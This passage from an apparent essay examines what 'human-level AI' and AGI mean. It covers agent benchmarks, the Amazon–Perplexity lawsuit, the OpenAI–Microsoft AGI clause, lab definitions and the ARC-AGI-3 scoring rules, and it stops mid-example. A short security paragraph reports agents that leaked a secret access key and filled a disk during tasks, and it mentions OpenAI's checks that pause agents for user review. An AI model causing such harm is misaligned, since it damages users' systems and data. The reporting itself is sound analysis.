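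Astra's full-completion rate can't be worked out from its partial score. It can't be above 72.6 per cent, but it could be far below. In June, for example, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed considerably fewer tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that the largest model in its family completed 21.2 per cent of tasks in August, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8 had, although its partial score of 53.3 was slightly lower.

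Astra seems to be much faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. That is less than half of the 1.6 hours a skilled person needs for the median task in the full set. By contrast, a 2025 study cited by *cua-speedrun* found that agents were slower than people on the original OSWorld. OpenAI also says Astra is better at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome, which was one of the weaknesses in June.

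### Earlier predictions and company plans

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar prediction before LeCun's lecture. In his November 2023 essay *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, he wrote that within five years people would no longer need different apps for different tasks and would instead tell their device what they wanted. He had already written about software agents of this kind in *The Road Ahead* in 1995.

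Gates's deadline is November 2028. People still use plenty of apps, so his prediction looks likely to fail if taken literally, although two years is a long time at the current rate of progress. In his essay, he stresses that an agent will know a great deal about its user, but he doesn't require it to have human-level intelligence.

The companies' own plans are as sweeping. An OpenAI strategy document for early 2025, which became public through the US antitrust case against Google, describes a "super assistant" that would serve as the user's interface to the internet. It should be able to help with any task that a "smart, trustworthy, emotionally intelligent person with a computer could do". This standard is more precise than LeCun's because it specifies a smart person instead of a typical one and includes only tasks that can be done with a computer.

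In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, announced a plan to turn Gemini into a "universal AI assistant" and said that making it a world model was a critical step. He therefore agrees with LeCun that world models are important, but wants to build on the kind of model that LeCun calls doomed. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that glasses would become our main computing devices.

LeCun told the NYU Center for Data Science that "a lot of" digital interaction would go through AI assistants, a weaker prediction than his claim that all of it would. With more than a billion people using assistants every week, that weaker prediction is well on its way to coming true.

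### Permission, security and habit

In May 2023 Bill Gates told an audience in San Francisco that people with a personal agent would never go to Amazon again, because the agent would go for them. Amazon has been trying to block such agents from its site.

Amazon's main opponent is Perplexity, an AI start-up whose browser, Comet, includes an optional assistant that can shop. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the start-up's AI products were not welcome in its store. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking. A district judge issued an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but a federal appeals court put it on hold and overturned it on 4 August.

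The outcome of *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Judge Smith reasoned that the user does, with the assistant's help, because the user's browser communicates directly with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never do. Smith also reasoned that the assistant can't be the one gaining access, because the law applies to persons, and "however advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool".

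The ruling is narrow. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that Amazon and others can still bring contract, tort or intellectual property claims. An agent that connects to a shop directly from its maker's servers might also fare worse in court than Comet.

On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. On 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of it but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

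The August ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon can still try to block them by technical means. It did this in September to Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and ignores their shopping history when it shows them products (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment details.

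Amazon presumably has a financial motive too. Perplexity's explanation, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, is that agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising Amazon shows its customers. Amazon also launched its own shopping agents in 2025.

A more intelligent assistant would still face most of these obstacles. For example, if Muse were as clever as the best human shopper, Amazon would have at least as much reason to block it.

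Security depends partly on ability. Some agents in *OSWorld 2.0* did harm while making progress on their tasks. One published a project that contained a secret access key. Another detected that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. More capable models may make fewer such mistakes. On OpenAI's internal test of unsafe computer use, which selects tasks that provoke misbehaviour, Astra scored 2.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0 per cent (lower is better). But OpenAI still uses automatic checks that can pause a task until the user reviews the next action, and it admits that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

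Trust also depends on the company behind the assistant. In November 2026, two users of Perplexity's Comet browser sued the company, alleging that Comet kept recording the websites they visited after they turned this off. One had used the browser for banking and the other to research a custody case. No court has ruled on the claims yet. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* says the suit seeks damages for everyone in the United States who turned off the recording and never opened the AI assistant. If that group is large enough for a class action, quite a few people have installed a browser built around an assistant and browsed without using the assistant.

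### Must the assistants be open?

LeCun's case for open-source AI rests on the same prediction, because whoever trains the assistants would influence what everyone reads and believes. He told Fridman in 2024 that the French government would never accept three American companies controlling its citizens' "digital diet". He argues that people need many different assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so he thinks this variety is only possible if companies release open models that others can adapt to their own languages and values.

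The first part of this argument is strong, and it applies long before M reaches 100 per cent. It would already be worrying if a few companies wrote the answers to half of all searches.

The weak point is the claim that open models will lead to diverse assistants. With browsers, for example, Chromium, the software underneath Google's Chrome, is open source, so anyone can build on it. Microsoft and Perplexity both have, yet most people still use Chrome. Openness hasn't settled the question of trust either, since the lawsuit against Perplexity concerns what the company added to Chromium. People also tend to use whatever comes with their phone, and an assistant built by a small group on an open model would face the same popup from Amazon as Meta's does.

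LeCun could fairly reply that a start-up like Perplexity might never have built a browser without Chromium. Open models make diversity possible, but they don't ensure that anyone will use the alternatives.

### What wide use has required

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025. Almost a year later, the best agent in the OSWorld 2.0 paper still failed to finish four out of five long office tasks. So AI came into wide use before it could match a skilled person at ordinary computer work, let alone learn to drive in 20 hours.

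Attracting a billion users did require human-level ability, but in a much weaker sense. An assistant has to be about as good as a typical adult at short tasks, such as drafting a letter or explaining a form, and much cheaper and quicker than asking someone. It can be hopeless at everything else, since users will do the rest themselves.

LeCun could answer that this explains only the first few per cent of M. The OSWorld 2.0 results give him some support, because the agents mainly failed to keep track of a situation, notice when it changed and check the result, which is close to his own list of what assistants lack. An assistant that takes over long software tasks will have to do these things about as well as a competent office worker. LeCun's standard is still much higher, since it includes housework and driving.

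People still do some digital tasks without AI assistants for reasons that have little to do with the assistants' ability. Amazon can block an agent from its site however intelligent the agent is, and many people prefer to write to their friends themselves.

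## OpenAI's stated goal and its AGI clause with Microsoft

OpenAI, which built the world's most widely used assistant, officially aims at AGI. In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promises to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In 2019 OpenAI put almost the same words into a contract with Microsoft, which was about to become a major investor. Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so a great deal of money depended on a comparison with humans that nobody had defined precisely.

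### The charter's definition, word by word

The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a thousand specialised machines could satisfy it together, as they could Nilsson's employment test. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at such work. Under that wording a single system has to do it all, so OpenAI could meet the charter's definition without meeting the contract's.

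"Highly autonomous" could describe what a system is able to do or what its owner lets it do. Some of OpenAI's agents pause until the user has reviewed the next action. If OpenAI removed that check, the agents would be more autonomous in the second sense but no more capable. On that reading, a company could delay reaching AGI by requiring a person to approve every step, or reach it sooner by dropping that requirement.

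"Outperform" requires more than human level, since a machine that exactly equalled people at every job would not qualify. But it doesn't specify which people, or whether cost counts, and neither does "human-level".

Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition of AGI as doing most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. This small change in wording makes the definition easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform humans and also counts physical work such as cleaning and roofing, because people pay for it.

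"Economically valuable" leaves out unpaid work, as Nilsson's list of jobs did. What counts as economically valuable also depends on the date. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and machines now outperform people at much of that work, but nobody considers farm machinery AGI. If the definition means whatever work is valuable at the time, the standard keeps changing, because work that machines do cheaply soon stops paying much. In the extreme case, machines could never do most of the valuable work, because any work they took over would lose its value.

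"Most" needs a unit. Imagine an economy of 100 workers in three occupations, and a system that outperforms the clerks and lawyers but not the cleaners:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Does the system outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million | No |
| Clerk | 30 | $60,000 | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Lawyer | 10 | $250,000 | $2.5 million | Yes |

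The system outperforms people in two of the three occupations, which account for 70 per cent of the pay but only 40 per cent of the workers. It is AGI if "most" is measured by occupations or pay, but not if it is measured by workers. The words "economically valuable" suggest measuring by pay. That would make the definition easier to meet without robots, because desk jobs tend to pay better than manual ones.

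OpenAI has used looser definitions too. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, an older page on its website, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. In an April 2025 court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". It didn't specify at what, so the description could include a program that outperforms humans only at chess.

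A loose definition of AGI does little harm in a mission statement, but OpenAI's charter also contains a promise that depends on the definition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what counts as success, and a rival with a stricter definition might deny being close when OpenAI thought it was.

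### How the clause worked

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collects what OpenAI has published about the deal over the years. In July 2019 OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of money for computing but that building a product to raise it would distract the company. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The arrangement worked roughly as follows:

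1. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, starting with $1 billion, and provided its cloud computing.
2. In return Microsoft could use and sell OpenAI's technology, provided that it fell short of AGI.
3. OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI.
4. The AGI system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and the other commercial terms.

According to OpenAI's own account, quoted by VentureBeat, Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models, although Willison and others describe the clause as ending all of Microsoft's rights. Rights to the older models would have been worth little if every customer wanted the new one.

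OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration only it could make. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but that Microsoft was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it agreed anyway.

According to the same report, OpenAI executives discussed how they might do it by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer and declaring it AGI. Programming is one occupation, so on a plain reading such an agent would fall far short of doing most economically valuable work. OpenAI could have argued that a system that can write any program can automate most desk work, and Microsoft could have replied that most people don't work at desks. The contract's definition would not have helped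 a judge much in deciding between these arguments.

### The hundred-billion-dollar threshold

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI by the profits OpenAI's systems could generate, which sounds easier to check. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

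Accounts differ on how the profit requirement fitted with the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats it as an addition, so a system would have to both outperform humans at most valuable work and earn the required profits. Futurism treats it as the test for "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could declare separately.

The $100 billion is the total that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive before reaching the caps on their earnings. OpenAI set these caps when it created its commercial arm in 2019, and any profits above them were to go to the nonprofit, as Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* explains. Microsoft probably expected most of the $100 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target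 of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or seven times its money.

Defining AGI by profit makes sense as protection for an investor, because Microsoft would not lose access to AGI until OpenAI could afford to pay everything it owed Microsoft. But profit depends on much besides what a system can do, so it fails as a measure of intelligence.

The time a model takes to earn $100 billion in profit can change even if its intelligence doesn't. Suppose a model brings in $60 billion a year and costs $50 billion a year to run. Its total profits reach $100 billion in ten years. If cheaper chips cut the running cost to $40 billion, it reaches that total in five. If instead a rival releases an equally good model and OpenAI has to cut its prices by a sixth, revenue falls to $50 billion and the model makes no profit.

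Apple shows the same thing. It made more than $100 billion in profit in its 2025 financial year, mostly by selling phones. A laboratory that built a machine more intelligent than any person and gave it away would make no profit from it.

The $100 billion threshold is also low compared with the charter's definition. It is less than 0.2 per cent of the more than $50 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. A system that outperformed people at most of that work could probably earn $100 billion quickly, unless competition drove its price down to its cost. A system that was very useful to programmers but to nobody else could also earn that much.

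The profit test is harder for an accountant to verify than it seems, because the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, which is a forecast, and the published extracts give no period. Without one, a product earning $2 billion a year would qualify if it lasted 50 years. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money at the time of the report and expected its first annual profit in 2029, so on a stricter reading AGI was many years away, whatever the models could do.

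### From a panel of experts to fixed dates

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft and its own conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft held a stake of about 27 per cent in the new corporation. Under the agreement, OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

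The companies also reduced what a declaration would do. Six months later they changed the terms again, and the two versions compare as follows:

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
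| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October terms Microsoft could no longer lose the models, but it still had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI reportedly pays it 20 per cent of revenue, although neither company has confirmed the figure. At that rate, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $10 billion on $50 billion in sales. Ámbito reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from its deals with OpenAI between July and September 2026, nearly 11 per cent of its revenue, but outsiders don't know how much of this was revenue share and how much was payment for cloud computing.

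The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as far above what leading models then needed. The companies used computing power as a measurable but rough substitute for intelligence.

The panel's members still need a definition of AGI to know what they are verifying. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that nothing in OpenAI's new funding deals changed the October terms. Willison quotes a line from the statement confirming that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same".

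OpenAI had removed the cap on profits in October, so "the maximum total profits" that investors could claim no longer had an obvious meaning. If the profit test was still in the contract, it must have relied on a figure fixed earlier.

The question soon mattered much less, because on 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced the amended terms in the right-hand column above. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. Its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

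They are almost certainly right about the payments and the licence, which now run to fixed dates, but they may be wrong about Microsoft's access to research methods. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor that access, so the access might still end early if a panel verifies AGI. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised the deal "again", but the change described in its headline dates from April.

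The companies amended the agreement partly because "AGI" was vague, but also because OpenAI wanted to sell through Microsoft's competitors and both companies wanted "greater predictability". Their lawyers and executives had strong incentives to make the term work. Over seven years they tried a board decision, a profit figure and a panel, then settled on calendar dates and a dollar cap. As a result, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been able to say that AGI is here without affecting what OpenAI pays Microsoft under the published terms.

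### An automated researcher by March 2028

The day before the amendment, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (2026). He kept the promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity and wrote that OpenAI wants to make "truly general AI" available as widely as it can. He gave no definition, comparison with humans or date. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise interpreted this as a shift of emphasis from the future to the present. Altman had already written in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

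OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal that covers only one occupation. As a step towards it, the company set a goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern goal by its own measurements.

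This is much easier to check than the charter's definition because it specifies the job, the comparison and, for the intern, the length of the tasks. It is still imprecise about autonomy. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours. A "researcher" presumably needs less help than that, but whether OpenAI meets the target will depend on how much less.

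AI researchers are a tiny fraction of the workforce, so OpenAI could meet its 2028 target and remain far from AGI as the charter defines it. It chose this occupation because it expects AI doing AI research to become "the determining factor" in the pace of progress within a few years. If that is right, a machine that can do this one job well could lead quickly to machines that can do most others. But a software researcher can't speed up everything. Most workers in the invented economy were cleaners, and robots that could do their work would still have to be built and tested in real houses.

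### What the other laboratories say they are building

Google DeepMind has stayed closest to the traditional aim. Demis Hassabis describes AGI as a system with all of people's cognitive capabilities. A safety paper from the laboratory in April 2025 used a more exact and demanding standard, considering systems that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper found it plausible that developers would build such systems by 2030.

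Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected "AGI" as imprecise in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and used "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wanted Meta to build "general intelligence", but by July 2025 he wanted "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Microsoft also began using the word "superintelligence" soon after the October 2025 agreement freed it to pursue AGI alone. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very capable systems that stay under human control and often specialise in one field, such as medicine. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency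 With In-House Frontier Models* describes the company's development of its own leading models since then.

Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has been unusually explicit among Chinese developers about aiming beyond AGI. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence.

| Developer | Term | Comparison with humans | Date |
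|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | None |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | One occupation | March 2028 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | All human cognitive capabilities | Plausibly by 2030 |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Surpasses human intelligence in every way | None, but "in sight" |
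| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | No overall comparison | None |
| Alibaba | AGI, then artificial superintelligence | Human-level first, then beyond it | None |

None of these developers has human-level AI in the ordinary sense, a machine about as capable as a typical person, as its final aim. Alibaba explicitly treats it as an intermediate step. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have largely stopped using "AGI" for what they are building, while OpenAI keeps the term in its mission but sets its deadline for something else. Google DeepMind still aims at AGI, but the version described in its safety paper would outperform 99% of skilled adults.

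Most of the new terms still compare AI with people, and some set a higher bar. Zuckerberg defined superintelligence to investors as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Taken literally, that is stricter than OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform humans only at "most" work. A system that beat every scientist, lawyer and programmer but was slightly worse than the best human counsellor at counselling couples would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not Meta's definition of superintelligence.

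## Two tests that score AI against people

The laboratories' definitions of AGI don't include a test that an outsider could run, and two groups of researchers have tried to supply one. One test compares a system with a well-educated adult on ten kinds of mental ability. The other, ARC-AGI-3, gives the system unfamiliar games and compares the number of moves it makes with the number that people made. On both tests, a score of 100 per cent means that the system has matched people. In October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on the first test. Five months later, no leading model scored more than 0.5 per cent on the second.

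### A well-educated adult in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Erik Brynjolfsson and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of LLMs. To turn the definition into a test, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major intelligence tests for people now follow. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, another co-author, helped develop the theory.

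Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, which suggests a shared ability behind them. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy. More than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a shape, are at the bottom, broad abilities, such as visual processing, are above them, and general intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers had been arguing about general intelligence largely without using this work.

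McGrew's 2009 version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and build their ten areas from the rest, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Smell and touch are among the abilities they drop. Each area is worth ten points:

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
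| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a rule for sorting cards from feedback alone | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from earlier conversations | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
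| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading an instruction | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores three out of ten for speed. It earns one point each for reading, writing and doing sums quickly, but it responds slowly to pictures and sounds, and its reasoning often takes a long time.

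The zero for long-term memory storage is more serious. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context every time it starts work. Developers partly hide this by giving the model a lot of text to read at once, such as all the code for a program. That works for a single task, but it is expensive and doesn't scale well to a job that takes weeks.

The test is a description of tasks, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best questions available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means two graders may give the same model different scores.

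Unlike the term "human-level" alone, the definition names the people it compares machines with, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, rates it highly for this. But the published scores cover two models and no people, so it is hard to tell what a well-educated adult would get. Few would get 100, since the sample questions include the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the value of *k* for which the integral of *kxe*⁻²ˣ from zero to infinity equals one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered every area, not merely a person with a degree.

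A system could therefore score below 100 per cent and still match most graduates. If a typical graduate would score 85 per cent, GPT-5, at 57 per cent, is 28 points behind that graduate, though it is 43 points short of a perfect score.

The score also doesn't measure whether a machine could do people's jobs. A well-educated adult can't rewire a house or fly a plane without training, and the test doesn't require a machine to do so either. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

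The audit also notes that the definition doesn't settle whether a system may wait for instructions. A machine might earn every point by answering questions and still be unable to run a project unsupervised. Such a machine would satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but not OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

### How much a zero should cost

Adding up ten areas with equal weights amounts to taking their arithmetic mean, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score

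(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 per cent.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the total to zero:

(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0 per cent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too forgiving. People's abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for example, needs working memory, and a severe weakness in one area can hold back the whole person. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages. If sᵢ is the score in area i and there are n areas, then

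AGI_p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at p = −1, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati's "coherence" score averages the results over every value of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24 per cent, less than half of GPT-5's original score. By the same method, the system with nine full marks and one zero would get just under 40 per cent.

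The stricter averages break down when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number. The result depends heavily on the number chosen. On GPT-5's published profile, replacing the zero for memory with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15 per cent, while replacing it with one per cent gives about 39 per cent. A system that remembers one per cent of what it should is hardly more useful than one that remembers nothing, so the gap between the two results is due more to the formula than to the model.

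To support the measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results than its original score was. Different versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. Scores on the puzzles have also risen quickly since. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model reached 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. If Opus 5 would still score zero for long-term memory storage, its coherence score could not be above 40 per cent, however well it did at everything else.

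A stricter average, such as the geometric mean, also gives absurd results for some people. A professor who has been deaf from birth would score close to zero for auditory processing, and therefore close to zero for general intelligence. With full marks elsewhere, she would score 90 per cent under the arithmetic mean, which is much more sensible. But the arithmetic mean would also give 90 per cent to someone who had full marks elsewhere but could not remember anything from one day to the next. That is far too generous, because such a person would struggle in almost any job.

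No formula that treats all ten areas alike can get both cases right. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the areas equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no long-term memory would be "functionally impaired", and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

The list of areas matters less than the choice of mean. McGrew's 2009 list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine areas equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 61 per cent. If its storage score rose from zero to a still poor 30 per cent of full marks, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 per cent and the geometric mean from zero to 54.

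### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, takes a different approach, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* sets beside the ten-area test. Instead of fixing one person as the standard, it ranks a system among adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
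| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rate breadth separately from performance. A chess program can be Superhuman at a narrow task, while a general system has to reach a level across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2023 they judged that no general system had yet reached Competent. Google DeepMind's safety paper of April 2025 uses the Virtuoso level as its standard.

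The two standards can give different results for the same system. Most well-educated adults can't translate a contract into Japanese, so a machine that does it badly may still outperform them. On the percentile scale, the machine is compared only with people who can translate, and it would have to outperform half of them to count as Competent. The percentile is more useful to a company deciding whether to replace a translator.

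Percentiles also show progress beyond the human standard, whereas the ten-area test gives at most ten points for mathematics, however good a system gets. But Morris and colleagues didn't supply a set of tasks, so two evaluators could choose different ones and put the same system at different levels.

### Games without instructions

Both schemes mostly measure what a system can already do. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead, an idea close to LeCun's definition of intelligence. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

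*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's latest test, a set of 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including five keys and an undo. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player can't rely on knowing that a key opens a door. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

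For example, in one maze-like game, the player has to get past guards and patrols. A new player has to find out which actions move what, then that the patrols move, and then what counts as winning.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games, which have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026), a paper that tests AI agents on them. The foundation keeps the other 110 games private, and made them harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It reports official scores for leading models on 55 of the private games, called the "semi-private" set.

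The score depends on how many actions a player takes. A player that forms a good theory of the game uses far fewer than one that tries everything at random. Only moves that affect the game count, so a machine can reason for an hour before each move without losing points.

### Whose moves set the standard

To find out how people play, ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to come to a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants earned about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, once only and without instructions. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, and sent the others back to their developers for changes.

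ARC Prize sets the standard for each level using only the people who completed it. It ranks them by number of actions and takes the middle player. With an even number of players, it takes whichever of the two middle players used more actions, so if four people finish a level, the one with the third-fewest actions sets the standard (this example is from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*).

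The standard was stricter at launch, when, according to The Decoder, it came from the second-best of ten players. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize switched to the median because, on at least one level, a good score depended on a lucky early choice.

If h is the number of actions in the human standard and a is the number the AI takes, the AI's score for a completed level is

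S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and its score for an unfinished level is zero. Squaring makes wasted moves expensive, because an AI that needs twice as many actions as the standard gets only a quarter of the credit. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 1.32. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on helping models see the games, gives the official scorer's version shown here.

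Later levels carry more weight, with level 1 counting once, level 2 twice and so on. Suppose an AI finishes four levels of a six-level game:

| Level | Human standard | AI's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (capped) | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Unfinished | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 60 | Unfinished | 0 | 6 |

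Its score for the game is

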